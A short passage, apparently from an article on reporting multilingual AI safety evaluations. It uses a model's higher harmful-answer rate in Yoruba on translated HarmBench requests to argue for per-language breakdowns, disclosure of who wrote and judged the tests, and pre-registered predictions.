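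The average rate of harmful answers across languages can be low even when the rate in one language is high. Apertus v1.5 8B gave harmful answers to 1.9% of the translated HarmBench requests overall, but to 15.5% of those in Yoruba. A useful report would list the number of requests in each language and how many the model refused, answered harmfully or misunderstood. It would also say who wrote the requests and who checked the judge's ratings.

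Developers could also publish a predicted rate and margin of error for each language before running the tests, then release the measured rates next to them. Canale similarly registered the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing which one fits.
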